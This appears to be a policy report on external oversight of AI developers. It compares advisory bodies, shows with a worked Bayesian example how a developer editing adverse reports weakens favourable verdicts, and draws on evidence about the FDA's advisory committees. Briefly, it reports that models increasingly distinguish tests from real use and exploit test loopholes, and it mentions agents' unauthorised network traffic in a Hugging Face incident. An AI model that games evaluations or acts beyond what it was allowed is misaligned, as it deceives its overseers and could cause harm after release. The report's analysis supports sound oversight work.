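Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. A government that acts too early may commit itself to measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN panel similarly warned that governments that wait for clear evidence may get it too late to use.

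The groups that issued these warnings overlap. Bengio leads both bodies and sits on the EU's panel. Bernhard Schölkopf, a German member of the UN panel, was a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, and at least ten members of the EU's panel helped write or review it. Many of the best-qualified people were bound to appear more than once, but a government that hears the same warning from three panels should not count it as three separate opinions.

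There is good evidence for part of the warning. Bengio and colleagues found that models were increasingly distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in tests. A model could therefore pass its safety tests and prove dangerous only after release, when the harm would be much harder to prevent.

This reasoning alone does not show that governments should adopt any particular measure. It would support action against almost any feared catastrophe, however unlikely, so it needs a separate reason to take the danger seriously. It also favours measures that are cheap and easy to reverse. If the fears proved mistaken, requiring developers to report incidents would do little harm, but banning a type of model could do a great deal.

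António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, nevertheless drew a simple conclusion from the preliminary report and told governments, "do not wait". Bengio went further in September, when he told the UN Security Council that governments should license the most advanced AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). He did so openly, but governments that oppose licensing may now find it easier to dismiss the assessments he leads as part of a campaign.

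Some of the delay in the evidence is avoidable, because developers see the results of their own tests long before anyone else. The UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* depend on what others publish, so they cannot shorten this delay. The EU's panel could shorten it by requesting the documents early enough, if the AI Office agreed.

Governments can also decide in advance what they will do. In a foreword to the February report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw drew attention to "if-then" safety commitments, in which a developer promises to take a particular step if tests reveal a particular danger. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that can break into well-defended networks until it has a safeguard that outside testers cannot get past. People can then debate the advantages and drawbacks of a step before anyone knows which company it will affect.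 Afterwards, advisers have only to judge whether the test results meet the agreed condition, though they still need to see those results.

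## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Most of the advisers in these cases needed permission to see the evidence, often from the people they were examining. The table compares the advisers on the five questions about appointment, pay, access, publication and the right to an answer.

| Adviser | Appointed by | Paid by | May see | Who controls publication | Must anyone answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
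| UK chief scientific advisers | Their departments | Their departments | Papers the department sends them | Mostly ministers | No |
| UK drugs council | Home secretary | Members unpaid; Home Office funds the staff | Mostly published research | Its advice is normally public | Ministers should explain a rejection, but no law requires it |
| Anne Glover at the European Commission | Commission president | The Commission | No authority over departments | Advice confidential; public remarks her own | No |
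| US nuclear Safety Board | President, with the Senate's consent | Federal government | Whatever it needs, by law | The board, except for classified and protected information | Yes, the energy secretary, normally within 45 days |
| Huawei laboratory and oversight board | Government set up the board; Huawei owned the laboratory | Huawei paid for the laboratory | Huawei's source code | The oversight board | No |
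| Company boards at Axon and OpenAI | The company | Usually the company | What the company shows them | Axon's board issued reports; OpenAI's council has no right to | No |
| METR's reviews of developers | The developer, by invitation | Donors | What the developer shares | METR, subject to redactions and sometimes a veto | No |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic, by invitation | Donors | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | METR, subject to narrow redactions | No |
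| Apollo inside OpenAI | OpenAI, by invitation | Unclear whether OpenAI pays | Material on four safety claims | Apollo, but OpenAI may have evidence removed | No |
| AISI | Ministers | British government | Models that developers agree to share | AISI, unless a minister objects | No |
| EU Scientific Panel | European Commission | European Commission | Documents the AI Office agrees to request | A secretariat the AI Office helps to run | AI Office must act on an alert or close it, but need not give reasons |
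| UN panel | General Assembly | Members have outside employers | What others publish | The panel | No |

Hardly any of these advisers has a right to a response. The energy secretary must respond to the nuclear Safety Board's recommendations, but the board now has too few members to make any.

Payment is a less reliable sign of independence than it seems. Huawei paid for the laboratory whose findings damaged the company so badly. METR takes no payment from developers, but it needs their consent to see confidential information. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have also given it free access to their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

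The power to appoint seems to matter more, because whoever holds it can get rid of an adviser without disputing their advice, by leaving a seat empty or not repeating an invitation.

### Access and the freedom to publish

Advisers with extensive access often cannot publish much. British chief scientific advisers keep most of their advice confidential, and METR had to leave most of its best evidence out of its November study of Anthropic. The UN panel can publish its conclusions freely but cannot demand documents.

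Advisers with deeper access do not always have less freedom to publish. The Huawei oversight board published harsh assessments of secret code, and the nuclear Safety Board's inspectors publish weekly reports from the weapons plants. METR (2026) saw unpublished material from Anthropic and still called the company's evidence inadequate. Among Anthropic's outside evaluators, those with more access also have more freedom, with SecureBio having the least of both and METR the most. OpenAI's well-being council has neither deep access nor a right to publish.

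Distinguishing the verdict from the evidence behind it helps explain the exceptions. Every adviser with deep access gave up the right to publish some evidence, usually for a good reason. But the verdict could often be published without that evidence, as the findings on Huawei were without the code. When an adviser cannot publish even a verdict, it is usually because a minister or a company wanted control over publication and could insist on it.

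An adviser can also publish the terms of its work. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its assessment, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the pilot. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions for its staff during a six-week project. These disclosures reveal no trade secrets and help readers decide how much to trust the eventual reports.

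A dozen cases are too few to establish a general rule, and they are not a representative sample. An adviser who had full access but could not publish would probably have left no public record, and so would not be in the table. The conflict between access and freedom to publish may therefore be worse than it appears from these cases.

### What a favourable verdict is worth

Readers who cannot see the evidence can learn something from a favourable verdict only if an unfavourable one was also possible.

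Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI system is unsafe. If it is unsafe, a reviewer has a 90% chance of finding the fault. If it is safe, the reviewer has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting one. The reviewer is free to publish and calls the system adequate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that the system is unsafe anyway:

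P(unsafe | "adequate") = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.02 / 0.78 ≈ 2.6%

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such systems, 200 are unsafe and 800 are safe. The reviewer mistakenly passes 20 of the unsafe systems and correctly passes 760 of the safe ones, so 20 of the 780 favourable reports are wrong. The other 220 reports are adverse, 180 of them about unsafe systems and 40 about safe ones.

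Now suppose the developer can make adverse reports look favourable by editing them, and readers cannot tell which ones it has edited. If it edits half of them at random, another 90 unsafe systems and 20 safe ones get favourable reports. Of the 890 systems that now have favourable reports, 110 are unsafe, so the chance that a system with a favourable report is unsafe rises to about 12%.

| Adverse reports the developer edits | Favourable reports per 1,000 systems | Favourable reports on unsafe systems | Chance that a system with a favourable report is unsafe |
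|---|---|---|---|
| None | 780 | 20 | 2.6% |
| One in ten | 802 | 38 | 4.7% |
| Half | 890 | 110 | 12.4% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

If the developer edits every adverse report into a favourable one, readers learn nothing from a favourable verdict. Editing only one in ten nearly doubles the risk that remains after a favourable verdict.

Adverse reports that are published remain useful evidence. About 82% of them concern systems that are unsafe, whatever share of the other adverse reports the developer has edited at random. This helps explain why Huawei's payments did little to discredit the laboratory's criticism. It also makes METR's complaints about Anthropic's evidence easier to trust than its agreement that the risk was low.

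If the developer vetoes half the adverse reports instead of rewriting them, a system with a favourable report still has a 2.6% risk of being unsafe, because no adverse reports have been turned into favourable ones. Readers who know that a review took place can also learn from a missing report, since 82% of the systems with missing reports are unsafe. Evaluators therefore have a good reason to announce a review before it starts. This works only if the developer cannot privately try several reviewers and publish the most favourable report.

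Poor access can do as much damage as editing. Suppose a reviewer is completely free to publish but sees so little that they have only a 50% chance of finding a real fault. A verdict of "adequate" then leaves a risk of 11.6% (0.10 / 0.86), almost the same as when a developer edits half the adverse reports of a reviewer with good access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the incident arose much earlier in development. A reviewer limited to such tests would have almost no chance of finding a fault of that kind, however free they were to publish.

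The example leaves out a lot. Its percentages are invented, and there is no reliable figure for how often evaluators miss a dangerous fault in an AI model. Safety is also a matter of degree, and real reports give reasons that readers can weigh. A second reviewer would help less than calculated if both reviewers tended to miss the same faults. A 2.6% risk might be tolerable for an embarrassing failure but would be far too high for a catastrophe.

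The editing in the example is also cruder than anything in the published agreements. A more likely problem is that evaluators soften their own reports to stay on good terms with a developer. Nobody can put a percentage on this softening, and readers would find it harder to detect than a redacted paragraph.

### How often the FDA follows its advisers

A reliable verdict changes nothing if nobody acts on it. The best figures on whether decision-makers follow advice come from outside AI.

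The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell medicines, often asks committees of mostly outside experts to vote on a drug, but their votes do not bind the agency. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) uses public records to compare votes from 2008 to 2015 with what the FDA then did. According to *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019), 404 of 759 meetings involved a vote, and the study covered 376 of these, mostly about whether to approve a new product.

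The FDA went against its advisory committees' advice 22% of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was more restrictive than the committee. Disagreement was more common when the committee was divided, and when the question was about the safety of a product rather than a new approval. Zhang and colleagues found no association between disagreement and members' conflicts of interest, but the conflicts could still have affected the committee's vote without affecting whether the FDA agreed with it.

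*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions matched 88% of the 298 votes that could be compared with them, but when the agency disagreed with a committee about a new drug, it was usually more lenient. It eventually approved 20 of the 60 new drugs that committees had voted against, and failed to approve only five of the 147 they had supported.

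The two studies seem to conflict mainly because the earlier one followed the drugs for a year, while the later one continued until November 2022. A company whose drug loses a vote can come back with better evidence, and half the approvals after a negative vote took more than 700 days. The FDA rarely reconvened the committee to consider the new evidence, so a late approval may rest on evidence the advisers never saw and does not necessarily mean that the agency ignored them.

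Agreement between the FDA and its advisers also doesn't prove that the advisers influenced the decision. Daval and colleagues suggest three explanations for the agreement: the advisers may persuade the FDA, they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or the FDA may organise the committee to favour the decision it wants. Neither study could show what the FDA would have done without a committee.

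The FDA has also asked for less advice, holding 18 advisory meetings in 2021, down from 50 in 2012. An agency could keep its rate of agreement with advisers high by not consulting them on decisions where it expects them to disagree. In 2021, for example, the FDA authorised a third dose of a COVID-19 vaccine for the general population without reconvening its vaccine committee, which had declined to endorse that step a few months earlier.

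The membership of these committees is less permanent than their name suggests. Half the voting members at 88 meetings between 2017 and 2021 were temporary, according to *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*. The FDA's actions matched the temporary members' recommendations at 87.5% of the meetings and the permanent members' at 80.7%. This difference could easily be due to chance, so it is little evidence that a continuing appointment makes an adviser more or less compliant.

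### Why American cities ignored successful trials

Between 2015 and 2019, the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began inside the British government, helped American cities test small changes to letters and emails. A city might simplify a reminder about an unpaid fine, then randomly send people either the old or the new version to see which worked better. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up all 73 trials in 30 cities by asking every department involved whether it had kept using the new version.

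Cities adopted only 27% of the changes tested in these trials, even though the changes were cheap and city staff had helped to design them and cleared the legal and political obstacles in advance.

The strength of the evidence made surprisingly little difference to whether cities adopted a change. They adopted 30% of the changes with a statistically significant benefit and 25% of those that seemed to make things worse. Adoption rose from 17% for the least effective third of the changes to 38% for the most effective third, but with so few trials this could be chance. Staff still recalled the results correctly in 14 cases out of 15.

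Adoption depended far more on whether the city already sent the letter or email before the trial. Cities adopted the change in 67% of trials (14 of 21) when they did, but in only 12% (6 of 52) when they had started a new communication for the trial. After the rest of those new communications were tested, the cities stopped sending anything. The gap remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city. They think the main cause was inertia, because editing an existing letter is much easier than arranging for someone to keep sending a new one.

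City employees also told the researchers that the most helpful measure would be for their leaders to make adoption a priority. They rated stronger evidence and simple reminders among the least helpful.

This study covered small improvements to letters in cities that had volunteered to work with the same consultancy. A developer deciding whether to delay a valuable model faces commercial pressures that a city sending parking reminders does not. The researchers also could not rule out an unobserved difference between old and new communications. Even so, it is worrying that good evidence so often failed to change policy even though almost nobody had a reason to resist it.

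### What a duty to respond would change

Neither study tested a duty to respond, but the results suggest that one would help most against inertia. If the cities had needed to accept or reject each result by a certain date, a senior person would have had to decide, and the cities would probably have kept some of the useful letters. A fixed procedure could also make advice part of an organisation's routine, which seems to have helped the cities that were already sending a letter.

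A duty to respond could also make disagreement more informative, as it did when the energy secretary rejected the advice on Savannah River. A developer that had to publish a reason for overruling an evaluator would find it harder to claim later that nobody had warned it.

But the duty cannot make anyone take the advice, and it doesn't supply the staff or money to carry it out. It may also discourage people from asking for advice, as David King feared when scientists proposed a similar rule for British ministers in 2009. The fall in FDA meetings shows that an agency can become less willing to consult, though it doesn't prove him right. To be useful, the duty would have to cover unrequested advice, which the law allows the drugs council and the nuclear Safety Board to give.

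### The proposal in *Who Can Say No?*

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) complain that embedded evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. They want developers to state publicly who inside the company can halt a model, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An adequate answer would include a named person, a date and a number that someone else can measure. The developer would also disclose whether it had ever used its power to halt a model or tested that power under independent observation.

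A new independent body would judge the answers and publish its reasons. It would have five to seven members from fields such as AI safety research, public health, law and investment, and none from a developer or fund under judgement. The proposal is unusually specific about removal and pay:

- Members would serve three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one.
- Developers and large investors that took part would pay into a common pool, from which no contributor could supply more than 20% of the money.
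- The body would have two years of funding before it published its first judgement.
- A developer would see the judgement first, and the body would publish the developer's response unchanged beside it.

Under these terms, an angry developer could not dismiss a member or cut off most of the money, which is better protection than nearly every adviser in the table has. But the terms don't cover who would choose the first members or fill a vacancy. If members filled vacancies themselves, they might keep choosing people who agreed with them, and nobody outside the group could remove them.

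The funding is also vulnerable because contributions are voluntary, and several contributors could leave together after a harsh judgement. The 20% limit protects the body if one leaves, since it requires at least five contributors.

The proposed body would also have limited evidence, because it would read developers' answers but not examine their models. It would not certify that the models were safe. It could confirm that OpenAI's safety committee has a named chair who has testified that it formally requested a delay twice, but it could not determine whether the committee should have made a third request.

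Rosenbacke and colleagues propose closer scrutiny by a separate team inside each developer, paid from a common pool, with power to stop a short list of actions. These might include releasing a model above a certain level of capability or letting agents work outside an isolated environment. Such a team would be more like a regulator than an adviser. Its power would rest at first on a contract, which they admit "binds least when it matters most", because a developer facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work elsewhere.

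They also want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They acknowledge that these durations would not measure safety, because the length of a check does not determine its quality. The Hugging Face incident supports their concern about delay. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

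The paper's main evidence is a list of 50 older safeguards, from football referees to the Swedish judges who publicly review draft laws. The authors chose these as illustrations and accept that none shows what would work for AI. Famous examples are also a biased sample, since safeguards that failed early or never caught on are easily forgotten. Three of the four authors also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend, which they disclose.

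The most useful part of the proposal may be the easiest to adopt. Any developer could publish how many decisions it changed after someone objected, and whether anyone had ever tested the power to stop a model. The proposal rightly favors counting changed decisions over counting stops, because a company that often has to stop things at the last moment may have been careless earlier. Publishing these figures requires no new body, and journalists and investors could start asking for them now.

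### Advisers without power

Advisers can make a decision look better than it is even when they have no power to change it. According to Daval and colleagues, the FDA cites supportive committee votes to bolster its credibility, as it did when it authorised a COVID-19 vaccine for children. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the agency, concludes that the FDA uses committees to gain public legitimacy but avoids reconvening them before controversial reversals, to protect its reputation. The later study of votes shows that the agency seldom reconvened them, but not that protecting its reputation was the reason.

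Developers could use their advisers in the same way. If OpenAI had launched sexually explicit conversations and nobody had leaked its well-being council's objections, some parents might reasonably have assumed that the experts approved.

This is a good reason to object to advisers whose terms are secret, but not to every adviser without a veto. In the worked example, a reader who wrongly believed the reviewer was free to report adverse findings would put the risk at 2.6% when it was about 12%. The reviewer might have helped to mislead that reader even by doing excellent work. A reader who knew that the developer could edit adverse reports would be less reassured. Advisers who can publish their terms and say when a developer has rejected their advice are therefore much less likely to give the developer undeserved credibility. Those who can do neither should probably decline the job, unless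 they have good reason to think they can change decisions in private.

Overruling public advice can also damage a decision-maker's credibility. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, after its advisory committee had voted almost unanimously against it. The vote was not binding, but it was public, and the agency came under heavy scrutiny for overruling it. If the committee had advised in private, the FDA could have approved the drug without the public knowing that its own experts had objected.
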